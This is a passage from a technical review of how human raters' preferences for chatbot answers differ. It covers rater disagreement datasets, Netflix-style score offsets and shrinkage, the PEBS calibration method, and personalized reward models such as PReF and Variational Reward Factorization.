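A rater can express a taste only if the answers differ in a way that matters to her. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the two groups' choices may look identical.

To find out how far people's preferences differ from what models usually write, the researchers ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. Three were hand-picked, with two at opposite ends of a dimension of human values and one balanced between them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

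Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones, and the other contrasts "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices ranged widely on both dimensions. When 21 leading language models answered in English, almost all their answers were secular and self-expressive, and the region those answers covered contained only 41% of people's scores.

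Some of the spread among people must be noise. A participant's position on each dimension was the average of her choices, coded 0, 0.5 or 1. She saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, so perhaps seven on each. If she picked at random among the three hand-picked answers, her average over seven prompts would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the 41% is a rough figure. But noise doesn't explain why the models' answers are concentrated at one end of each dimension.

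Developers usually generate candidate answers by drawing several independent samples from one or more models. Raising the temperature setting makes the choice of words more random, but different words can still express the same values. Averaged over the models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Independent sampling tends to leave out answers that a model rarely gives. For example, a model that gives a traditional answer one time in 25 will include one in a set of four only $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 15\%$ of the time.

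Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction did not mention traditional or survival values. They used this method to produce candidate answers for Community Alignment, with an ordinary Llama answer as the fourth option at the first turn.

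They then tested how much the candidate answers affect what a model can learn. Using PRISM's opening prompts, they compared three sets of answers: the original ones from 21 models, new ones sampled independently from one Llama model, and new ones from the same Llama model using negatively correlated sampling. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o picked whichever answer better fitted one of the four values, simulating a rater who cared only about that value. The researchers used these picks to train or prompt two Llama models, and the same judge compared the results with the models' original behaviour.

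The fine-tuned models beat their original versions only slightly more often than chance with the original PRISM answers or the independently sampled ones, but roughly 70 to 90% of the time with deliberately varied answers. Asking one model for varied answers was therefore much more useful than sampling 21 models independently.

This experiment shows that a rater's taste for particular values could be strong and still leave almost no trace in PRISM. When a personal model fails to improve on the population model there, the similarity of the answers is one possible reason. The result doesn't rule out personal taste in PRISM, because a rater who likes long answers or dislikes refusals had plenty of chances to show it. The experiment also used no human preferences, and its judge made mistakes. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons from PRISM, the judge was right 85.8% of the time on the traditional–secular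 dimension and 78.3% of the time on the other.

Deliberately varying the answers makes tastes easier to detect, but it also changes how much raters disagree, just as Hönekopp's choice of faces did. Offering a religious answer alongside secular ones will create disagreement that ordinary chatbot answers would not. Any private share estimated from Community Alignment therefore applies to its deliberately varied answers and may be too high for the answers users normally see.

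### What raters disagree about

Two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, offer evidence about the sources of disagreement. Four people judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five did in HelpSteer2. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements where nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement between two raters, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

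The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by apparent cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages overlap. The table gives the main causes.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
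| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Different styles of refusal accounted for another 20% in MultiPref but none in HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. Over 75% of cases involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt.

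This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and answers, without checking whether the same raters disagreed in the same way again. If one answer is long and the other short, length is a plausible reason for a split whether raters have firm tastes about length or just find the choice difficult. Disagreement caused by an ambiguous prompt is also an odd example of taste, since a rater might read the prompt differently next time.

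Four people with the same tastes can still disagree often because of noise alone. Suppose all four prefer the same answer in each pair, and each picks it nine times out of ten. They will be unanimous on only $0.9^4 + 0.1^4 \approx 66\%$ of pairs and split on the other 34%. If each picks it eight times out of ten, they will split on 59%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 39% in MultiPref, where raters could declare ties and the researchers set aside cases of only slight preference.

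Pairs where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions are better candidates for real differences in taste. These made up 74 of 500 test examples in MultiPref and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2.

Ordinary population-level reward models are bad at identifying divisive pairs, where a developer could look for personal taste. *Diverging Preferences* reports that a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 79.8% on pairs where raters diverged and 78.6% on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 66.3% and 66.9%, which are still almost equal. A large score difference from such a model is therefore poor evidence that raters agree.

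### Identical answers with different scores

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, because a model sometimes gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100, collected 44 cases in which a model gave a rater the same answer to the same prompt and the rater's scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The average gap was 35 points.

They read each case and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to express. For example, one rater gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate answer about whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for an outdoor treasure hunt). In 14 cases, they thought the rater had weighed legitimate considerations differently each time. They attributed four cases to confusion or carelessness, as when a rater gave 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt. They attributed the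 last case to an unsettled view on a contested question.

We can't tell from these 44 cases how often raters contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues started with pairs of scores at least 15 points apart and then kept only those with identical answers. This excluded every repeat that a rater scored consistently. If participants scored identical answers twice on 100 occasions, the rate of large gaps would be 44%, but with 1,000 occasions it would be 4.4%. The content is also unusual, since 18 of the cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. Some of the identical answers may also have appeared side by side, because PRISM's later turns show two answers from the same model. A rater who scores these differently may be trying to separate two answers that she assumes must differ, rather than changing her mind over time.

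Two other figures in the same paper are easy to mistake for measures of how often raters score the same exchange differently when they see it again. Among 683 pairs of closely similar exchanges, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but not all of the pairs were exact repeats. A wider search found gaps that large in 55% of 43,933 pairs, but many of those pairs seem to be different answers to the same prompt, which a consistent rater could score very differently.

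Kirk and colleagues offer a better guide to everyday noise in PRISM scores. They recommend treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than about 5 to 10 points, based partly on how participants scored duplicated answers. Even with a 5-point threshold, a fifth of comparisons between two models count as ties.

### Which shares can be estimated

The table applies the variance components from the face studies to each dataset.

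| Source of variation | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' average scores | Yes, but mixed with each rater's choice of prompts | No, because raters choose and don't score |
| Shared judgment of particular answers | Mostly by predicting it from the text | Yes, on shared prompts |
| Taste and noise combined | Mostly with the population model's errors included | Yes, on shared prompts |
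| Noise alone | Only from accidental repeats, often of formulaic replies | Only if raters choose again from the same answers |
| Taste that recurs across prompts | Yes, from about 6 conversations per person | Yes, from about 26 conversations per person |

Researchers can estimate taste that recurs across prompts without having anyone judge the same answer twice. A personal model's gain on held-out conversations gives a lower limit on the amount of taste, because the model will miss any preference that the rater had too few chances to show. In PRISM, even this lower limit may be too high, because a rater who keeps asking similar questions can appear to have a personal taste when the preference actually comes from the topic.

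The disagreement on Community Alignment's shared prompts gives an upper limit on the private share for those answers, since it includes all the noise. The true share lies between the two limits, and narrowing that range would not take an enormous amount of new data. Simulations by the Princeton psychologists suggest that about 60 raters judging 30 items twice is enough for a reasonable estimate with numerical ratings. Single choices carry less information and would probably require more data.

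## Scale habits: film ratings and chatbot scores

PRISM records each judgment as a score from 1 to 100, and two people with the same taste can give the same answers very different scores. Suppose a population model assigns rewards of −1, 0 and 1 to three answers. One rater scores them 60, 70 and 80, and another scores them 30, 50 and 70. Both put the answers in the same order, but the second rater's scores are lower and more spread out. A rater's scale habits are how high her scores tend to be and how widely they spread, apart from what she likes.

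We can write each rater's scores as a slope times the reward, plus an offset. The first rater has a slope of 10 and an offset of 70, and the second has a slope of 20 and an offset of 50. A model that used the average slope and offset for both would predict 45, 60 and 75, and miss every score by 5 to 15 points. Giving each rater her own slope and offset removes this error, but we learn nothing from them about what either rater likes.

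### Predicting film ratings without taste

Researchers learned how much scale habits matter from the Netflix Prize. In October 2006, Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to some 18,000 films. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict a set of withheld ratings with 10% less error than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix measured error by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

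Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describes part of the winning entry. He began with a baseline that contains no personal taste in films. It predicts user $u$'s rating of film $i$ as

$$b_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is the user's offset and $b_i$ is the film's offset. In Koren's example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and a critical user called Joe tends to give 0.3 less. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9.

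This is the model of face ratings without the rater-by-item interaction. The film offset represents shared judgment. The user offset is largely a scale habit, although people who give higher ratings may also like the items somewhat more, as Hönekopp found with faces. In the Netflix data, user and film offsets varied by similar amounts, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.48 stars respectively (Koren and Bell, *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*).

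To model taste, Koren and Bell give each film a list of numbers describing its qualities, and each user a matching list describing how much she likes those qualities. One quality might be the amount of action. The model multiplies each pair of numbers and adds the products to the baseline. It learns both lists from the ratings, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. Unlike the interactions in the face studies, these lists can predict a user's rating of a film she has never rated, because other people's ratings show what the film is like.

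*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reviews the contest from a statistical perspective. The table combines prediction errors reported in that review with those from Koren and Bell. The last column gives the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the global mean, which is roughly the share of variance explained.

| Information used in the prediction | Error (stars) | Variance explained |
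|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 1.1296 | 0% |
| User's average rating | 1.0688 | 10.5% |
| Film's average rating | 1.0528 | 13.1% |
| Global mean and both offsets | 0.9841 | 24.1% |
| The same, with shrinkage | 0.9799 | 24.7% |
| Offsets and taste | 0.9009 | 36.4% |
| Offsets and taste, with changes over time and which films the user rated | 0.8799 | 39.3% |
| Winning combination of many models | 0.8554 | 42.7% |

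The first four errors come from one set of ratings and the others from another, but the two sets are closely comparable because Netflix split them at random. The offsets explained about a quarter of the variance, and adding taste to the same baseline explained another 12 percentage points, about half as much as the offsets.

Even the winning entry left 57% of the variance unexplained. Some of this must be noise, and the rest is taste or shared judgment that the models missed. The data include only one rating per user and film, so we can't separate the noise from the rest as we could with repeated face ratings. Feuerverger and colleagues think the winning entry came close to the best accuracy possible with these data, partly because people don't rate consistently. The taste share applies only to films that people chose to rate. It might be larger if people rated a random selection, including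 the kinds of film they normally avoid.

### A better baseline can still recommend the same films to everyone

Koren then improved the baseline without modeling personal taste. He let film offsets change over time and gave each user a separate offset for each day, because a user's ratings on a given day tend to cluster around a single value. He suggests that this could reflect the user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account. These changes reduced the error to 0.9605. Some people spread their ratings more widely than others, so he also gave each user a multiplier for the film offsets, which reduced the error to 0.9555.

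The largest improvement came from letting each film's offset depend on how many films the user rated that day. The error fell to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's 0.9514. But Koren warns that even an accurate baseline cannot produce personalised recommendations. Joe's offset lowers his predicted rating for every film by 0.3 stars, so his highest-predicted film is the same as everyone else's.

Koren thinks the daily count matters because people who rate many films at once are often remembering films they saw long ago. Those who loved a popular film remember to rate it, while those who disliked it may have forgotten it. Most of the benefit of including the count disappeared when he added taste to the model, so this baseline had already captured some of what the taste model would explain. The contribution we attribute to taste therefore depends on what the baseline includes, as in Chen and colleagues'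 analysis of PRISM.

### How shrinkage works

Netflix users rated about 209 films on average, but many rated fewer than five, and an average of so few ratings is a poor guide to a person's habits. Koren's simplest method therefore shrinks each user's offset. It subtracts the global mean and the film's offset from each of the user's $n$ ratings, adds up the results, and divides by $n + 10$. This is the same as multiplying the user's average difference by $n/(n+10)$, so a user with 10 ratings keeps half of her apparent offset, and one with 90 ratings keeps 90%.

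Koren chose the constant 10 by testing which values predicted best. Feuerverger and colleagues show that, in a simplified case, the best constant is $\sigma^2/t$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single ratings around the baseline prediction and $t$ is the variance of true offsets between raters. With this constant, the weight on a rater's own estimate becomes

$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/t} = \frac{t}{t+\sigma^2/n} = \frac{t}{t+V}.$$

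The sampling variance $V = \sigma^2/n$ measures how much the estimate would vary if we repeatedly drew $n$ new ratings from the same rater. More ratings make $V$ smaller and so increase the weight.

For example, suppose $t=4$ and $V=12$. The weight is 4/16 = 0.25, so if a rater's scores average 8 points above the population's, the best estimate of her offset is 2 points. With four times as much data, $V$ falls to 3, the weight rises to 4/7 ≈ 0.57, and the same average gives an estimate of about 4.6 points.

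This weight balances two sources of error. With weight $w$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$w^2V + (1-w)^2t.$$

The first term is noise from the rater's limited data, and the second is the error from ignoring part of her real difference from the population. In the example with less data, the expected squared error is 12 if we use her raw estimate, 4 if we ignore her data and treat her as an average rater, and 3 if we give her estimate a weight of 0.25.

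Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the prior assumption about a new rater comes from data on other raters.

### A slope and an offset for each PRISM rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a single-author workshop paper, applies this idea to chatbot scores. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It models the score that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$ as

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, \hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji},$$

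where $\hat r(x_{ji})$ is the population model's reward for the answer, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's slope, $\beta_j$ is her offset and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is whatever remains.

Raj first trained one reward model on preference pairs pooled from many PRISM participants. Raj then plotted each rater's scores against the model's rewards and fit a straight line, which gave a slope and an offset for that rater. These estimates vary partly because of noise, so Raj estimated $t$ for the slopes by subtracting the average sampling variance from their variance across raters. PEBS shrinks each slope toward the population average with the weight $t/(t+V)$. It treats the offsets the same way, with their own $t$ and $V$.

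A rater's slope can be harder to estimate than her offset because the precision of the estimate depends on how much the rewards vary as well as on how many answers she scored. If she saw only answers with nearly equal rewards, her scores would show little about how she responds to better or worse ones. Her estimated slope would then have a large sampling variance, and PEBS would shrink it strongly.

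Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by fitting each rater's line to four-fifths of their scores, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every score had been predicted once.

| Method | Error (points) | Change from population fit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
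| Separate slope and offset, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the 8.58% reduction runs from 7.59% to 9.42%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it comes from fitting each rater separately, and shrinkage contributes 0.40 points.

This makes sense given how much data most PRISM raters supplied. Raj estimates that the raters' offsets have a variance of 115.7 (a standard deviation of about 11 points) and that single scores have a standard deviation of 23.5 points around the population fit. The best constant for shrinking the offsets is therefore about $23.5^2/115.7 \approx 4.8$, similar to the constant of about 4 that Feuerverger and colleagues estimate for Netflix. A rater's own average should then count as much as the population's after about five scores. The average participant scored about 49 answers, so her own average gets a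 weight of around 0.9 and shrinkage has little effect.

Shrinkage matters more for raters with less data. In Raj's tests, separate fits needed about 20 scores per person to match the population fit, while shrunken fits beat it with five or more. But with about three scores, the shrunken fits did worse than the population fit. The ideal weight should never do worse on average, so the estimated weights were probably poor with so little data. In the main test, 28.1% of raters got worse predictions from PEBS than from the population fit. A rater with unusual habits and few scores is especially at risk of worse predictions, because the method will treat her as more typical than she is.

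The improvement is also smaller in stricter tests. Training on each rater's earlier scores and predicting her later ones gave a reduction of 7.55%, and holding out whole conversations gave 5.88%. In the main test, scores from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data. A person's scores within a conversation are likely to be similar because the responses share a topic and often come from the same model, so part of her fitted offset may reflect the conversation rather than her own scoring habits. The 5.88% figure therefore better indicates how well the method would predict scores in a new conversation. On that test, P-GenRM, a reward model that groups users by learned types, did better than PEBS, with a reduction of 8.13%.

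### Why the same answer still wins

PEBS makes better predictions of scores but, as Raj proves, it can't change which answer in a pair has the higher predicted score, as long as the rater's slope is positive. For any two answers A and B,

$$\big(\alpha_j\hat r_A + \beta_j\big) - \big(\alpha_j\hat r_B + \beta_j\big) = \alpha_j(\hat r_A - \hat r_B).$$

The offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and multiplying by a positive slope does not change the sign of the difference. If the population model scores A higher, the calibrated model does too, for every rater. For the same reason, both models give the highest score to the same answer, however many answers there are.

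The proof holds only if the slopes are positive, which PEBS does not guarantee. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, which reverses the predicted order for that person. This did not visibly change overall pair accuracy, which was 0.6834 with both the population fit and PEBS. The 8.58% improvement in predicting scores therefore came with no improvement in predicting choices.

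PEBS could hardly have changed the predicted order, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence of whether PRISM raters differ in taste. The result from Chen and colleagues was more informative, because the individual feature weights they tried could have changed the order but did not improve it.

A rater's slope can still change how confident a prediction is. In the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling the slope doubles the score difference and moves the predicted probability further from 50%. Raj reports that the average prediction loss on held-out pairs, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell by 5.7%. The loss on a typical pair hardly changed, and a minority of raters accounted for the gain. Raj describes them as having unusual offsets, which is puzzling because a rater's offset cancels when we compare two of her scores. Differences in slope seem a likelier explanation.

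Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained two language models on the new labels. Pair accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for one model and 12.90 for the other. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only adjusting an existing model's scores. But the raters in this test had contributed nothing to the training data, so the gain can't have come from knowing their individual habits or tastes.

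### Most of the gain comes from offsets

Raj tested offsets and slopes separately to find out which part of PEBS produced the improvement on PRISM. Individual offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Adding slopes to the offsets reduced the error by about one more percentage point.

The offset part of the gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers. We should expect this, because a rater's offset can improve predictions without any knowledge of what she is rating. If one person usually gives scores around 80 and another around 50, predicting 80 for the first and 50 for the second will beat predicting 65 for both.

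Most of the improvement on PRISM therefore reflects how high people's scores tend to be. If a researcher judged profiles by their error in predicting scores, a profile containing only a rater's average would beat both the population model and a profile containing a stranger's average. It would appear to pass both tests for a personal part, although it couldn't help a chatbot choose between two answers and would show no gain when tested on held-out choices.

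The small contribution from slopes is harder to interpret. It disappears when the rewards are scrambled, so it depends on how raters respond to the answers. A slope may be steep because the rater uses the whole scale, or shallow because her taste differs from the population's and the population's rewards are a poor guide to what she likes. Raj finds that slopes differ between PRISM raters much more than noise would produce and attributes this to differences in values. Stable differences in how people use the scale could also explain it. Even if taste is partly responsible, a shallow slope shows only that a rater responds weakly to what most people like, and we would need a different model to find out what she likes instead.

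These proportions may not hold for other datasets. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, but individual offsets alone or individual slopes alone made predictions worse. Each person rated every prompt, for a total of 15,000 ratings, so the raters' choice of prompts can't explain the gain, though it might in PRISM.

### Demographics and failures on other models

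Demographic characteristics are a poor substitute for a few of a new user's own scores when estimating her scale habits. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with PRISM participants' age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the link between gender and offset remained statistically significant, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

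PEBS also failed badly with some reward models. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2, Raj trained models to predict how coherent an answer was, then applied the same correction. Compared with the population fit, the correction raised the error by 171% for a model based on Llama-3-8B and by 110% for one based on Yi-1.5-34B, but lowered it by 42% for one based on Phi-3-medium-14B.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Raj treated each of its five scoring categories, such as coherence and verbosity, as a rater. This experiment therefore did not involve differences between people. The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence score to every answer. With so little variation in the rewards, the estimated slopes could be unreliable, but Raj does not claim to have established the cause. When Raj trained the same two base models to predict verbosity instead, the correction reduced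 the error in coherence scores by about 43%. On PRISM and PluriHarms, where the raters were real people, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried, including one based on a smaller Llama model. Developers should therefore check the method on held-out scores with the reward model they plan to use.

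## Reward models with personal weights: the reported gains

A rater's slope and offset can't change which of two answers a model expects her to pick. To predict different choices for different people, developers often have a reward model score each answer on several qualities, then give each user her own weights on those qualities:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a reward function that all users share, while the short list of weights $w_{u1},\dots,w_{uK}$ is specific to user $u$. Koren and Bell's model of taste in films works similarly, but it needs other people's ratings of a film to learn its qualities. Here a neural network computes an answer's qualities from its text, so the model can score answers that nobody has rated.

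Suppose the two shared functions are detail and warmth, and a patient asks a chatbot what to expect from a knee operation. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 1 and 2.

| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 77% |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 35% |

Both users like both qualities, but Ana would probably pick A and Ben would probably pick B.

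### Fitting a new user's weights

A developer first trains the network and the training raters' weights together, using choices labelled with who made them, and then freezes the network, so a new user adds only $K$ unknown weights. Since a choice depends on the difference between two scores, the developer can estimate these weights by logistic regression on the differences in detail, warmth and so on.

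For example, a new user might judge four pairs of answers that are equally warm but differ by one unit of detail. She picks the more detailed answer three times. The weight on detail that makes these choices most probable is $\ln(3/1) \approx 1.1$, because $\sigma(1.1)$ is 75%. She then judges four pairs that differ by one unit of warmth and picks the warmer answer twice, so her weight on warmth is 0.

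One different choice can change these estimates a lot. If she had picked the more detailed answer two times out of four, her weight on detail would also have been 0. If she had picked it all four times, there would be no best weight, because a larger one would always make her choices more probable. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, prevent this in their model, PReF, by adding a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k w_{uk}^2$ to the quantity they minimise. In our example, a penalty with $\beta = 1$ gives a weight of about 1.0 for four picks out of four and 0.5 for three.

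This is a kind of shrinkage that pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward the population average. A user who has made no choices therefore has weights of zero, and the model scores all answers equally for her. Penalizing distance from the average user's weights would start her with the average user's scores, which seems better when people share much of their judgment.

PReF also chooses which pairs to show. If a user's choices show that she likes detail but don't yet show how she feels about warmth, the most informative next pair is one that differs in warmth. In tests with simulated users, PReF did as well with answers to 15 pairs chosen this way as with answers to more than 40 random pairs.

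### Why the number of raters matters

Barreto and colleagues call their version of this design a reward-feature model. They ask how far a model's average loss on its training data can lie from its average loss on new choices, including choices by new people. The loss on a choice is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the answer the rater picked. For $m$ raters who each make $n$ choices, they prove that for any fixed model the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

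$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$W$ is how much the loss varies from choice to choice for a typical rater, and $B$ is how much the average loss varies between raters. When $m$ is large, the bound is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}.$$

Collecting more choices from each rater reduces $W/n$ but not $B$, because asking more questions won't make an unusual group of raters typical. Adding raters reduces both parts.

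For example, suppose $W = 0.09$, $B = 0.01$, and the developer can collect 1,000 choices. Then $\sqrt{(W/n+B)/m}$ is 0.033 with 10 raters making 100 choices each, and 0.010 with 1,000 raters making one choice each. Even an unlimited number of choices from the same 10 raters would only reduce it to 0.032.

Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when as many raters as possible make one choice each. This is good advice for covering a population, but a reward-feature model must also learn a list of weights for each training rater, which one choice can't determine. A developer also needs several choices from each rater to check that a taste recurs.

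According to the theory, personal weights do harm when all users have the same preferences. The weights can't improve on the best population model, and the more flexible model will generally need more data to do equally well.

### Raters made from thirteen likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. They took about 61,000 pairs of answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback and measured 13 features of each answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each rater liked or disliked each feature and always picked the answer with the higher total score across the features. They did not give the reward-feature model these features, so it had to learn its own.

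Given ten choices from each of 500 new raters, the model with personal weights predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly. The researchers compared it with a population model trained on the same data, so this part of the comparison is sound. They also refitted only the population model's final layer to each new rater's ten choices. This did no better than the unchanged population model, which suggests that a network trained without rater identities can fail to learn the features on which people differ.

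However, the size of the gain depends on how the simulated raters are set up. One setting, $p$, is the probability that a rater likes any given feature. At $p = 0.5$, every rater has an equally likely opposite who would reverse all her choices, so no population model can beat 50% on average. The raters' choices contain no noise, but there is no shared judgment for the model to learn. As $p$ rises, the raters become more alike, so the population model improves and personal weights add less.

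A second experiment used existing reward models as the raters, with 50 choices from each new rater. The reward-feature model matched or beat the population model in most cases. These raters reflect real people's preferences only as group averages, which Barreto and colleagues think hides some of the disagreement between individuals. But they also removed every pair on which two or fewer of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority. As with Hönekopp's middle half of faces, judgment looks more personal on the remaining pairs than it would on the full set.

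### PReF: what "PRISM" means in the results

PReF learns its shared functions from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. This requires many users to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants mostly judged answers that nobody else saw, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the participants and supply 50 judgments for each prompt. Their other dataset, Attributes, has 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise or verbose answers.

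With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF had a 10–15% better AUC than the population baseline, a single reward function trained across users. AUC measures how well a model's scores separate the responses a user prefers from those she doesn't. The researchers also used each reward model to steer a chatbot and had a language model judge the results against the chatbot's original responses. PReF's win rate was about 10% better than the baseline's on PRISM and more than 25% better on Attributes.

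The baseline is again fair, but the users in both datasets are simulated. The PRISM figure shows that PReF can learn the differences between participants as a language model plays them from their profiles. Real participants may differ less consistently, or in other ways.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran one test with people. Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 choices, which PReF used to estimate their weights. Each volunteer then compared 15 personalised answers with default answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

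The researchers point out that GPT-4o was already tuned to general human preferences, so beating it is a real achievement. But the result doesn't show that the gain came from tailoring answers to each volunteer. If most volunteers wanted more elaborate answers than GPT-4o gives by default, for example, making the same adjustment for everyone would also have won. Comparing the personalized answers with answers tuned to the average volunteer, or to a different volunteer, would have settled the question.

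### Variational Reward Factorization: allowing for uncertainty

PReF describes a user by a single list of weights, whether she has made three choices or three hundred. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe her instead by a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu_u$ for what she seems to like and a variance $\sigma_u^2$ for how uncertain that is. A network turns each of her choices $i$ into a small distribution of its own, and the model combines them:

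$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu_u = \sigma_u^2\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Four choices with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.25, and a choice with a smaller variance counts for more in the mean. The combined variance does not depend on whether the choices agree, so it does not measure how noisily the user chooses.

The model places a few shared preference styles in the same space, each with its own reward function, and gives more weight to the styles nearest the user. If those styles disagree about a pair, the model's prediction is less confident. Suppose a user's weight is split equally between two styles, where one scores A 3 points above B and the other scores A 1 point below B. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of picking A. The variance around that average is 4, so the model divides the difference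 by $\sqrt{1+4\pi/8} \approx 1.6$, which lowers the chance to 65% but leaves A as the predicted pick. The adjustment affects accuracy through training, because the model learns less from pairs on which the styles conflict.

Lee and colleagues tested Variational Reward Factorization on scores from real PRISM participants, using about nine preference pairs per person to estimate the weights. It predicted 61.8% of held-out choices, compared with 60.1% for a population model trained on all the training participants' choices. Among the other personal models, PAL predicted 60.8%, while LoRe (60.0%) and VPL (59.2%) did no better than the population model.

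The 1.7-point gain was measured on real people against a suitable baseline, but it may not come entirely from modeling personal taste, because the two models differ in more than their use of personal weights. When the researchers kept the personal weights but trained with the ordinary loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the population model. The personalized model's lead over PAL, its closest competitor for new participants, was largest (1.9 points) when each model had seen only one choice from the participant. One choice reveals very little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from better predictions of people in general.

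The predicted probabilities also improved. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted and actual frequency of a choice fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Some of this improvement could be achieved without personal information, since making an overconfident population model's predictions less extreme would also narrow the gap.

Lee and colleagues also tested PReF, using PersonalLLM, a dataset whose simulated users are weighted mixtures of ten reward models. On the dataset's most diverse version, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1% for new users, who supplied nine choices each. The population model, which isn't personalized, did better for the new users, at 90.5%. PReF's advantage after a few answers therefore doesn't carry over to users who agree more with each other.

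The population model did so well because Lee and colleagues paired the highest-scoring of eight answers with the lowest-scoring one for each user. Even users with different tastes tend to agree on which answer is better when the gap is that large.

### The same methods on real and constructed disagreement

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences about matters such as style and expertise. In the paper's version of PersonalLLM, eight reward models act as the users. In TL;DR, human annotators judged pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the paper used data from the five most prolific annotators. Its population model was trained on the majority votes of the same users.

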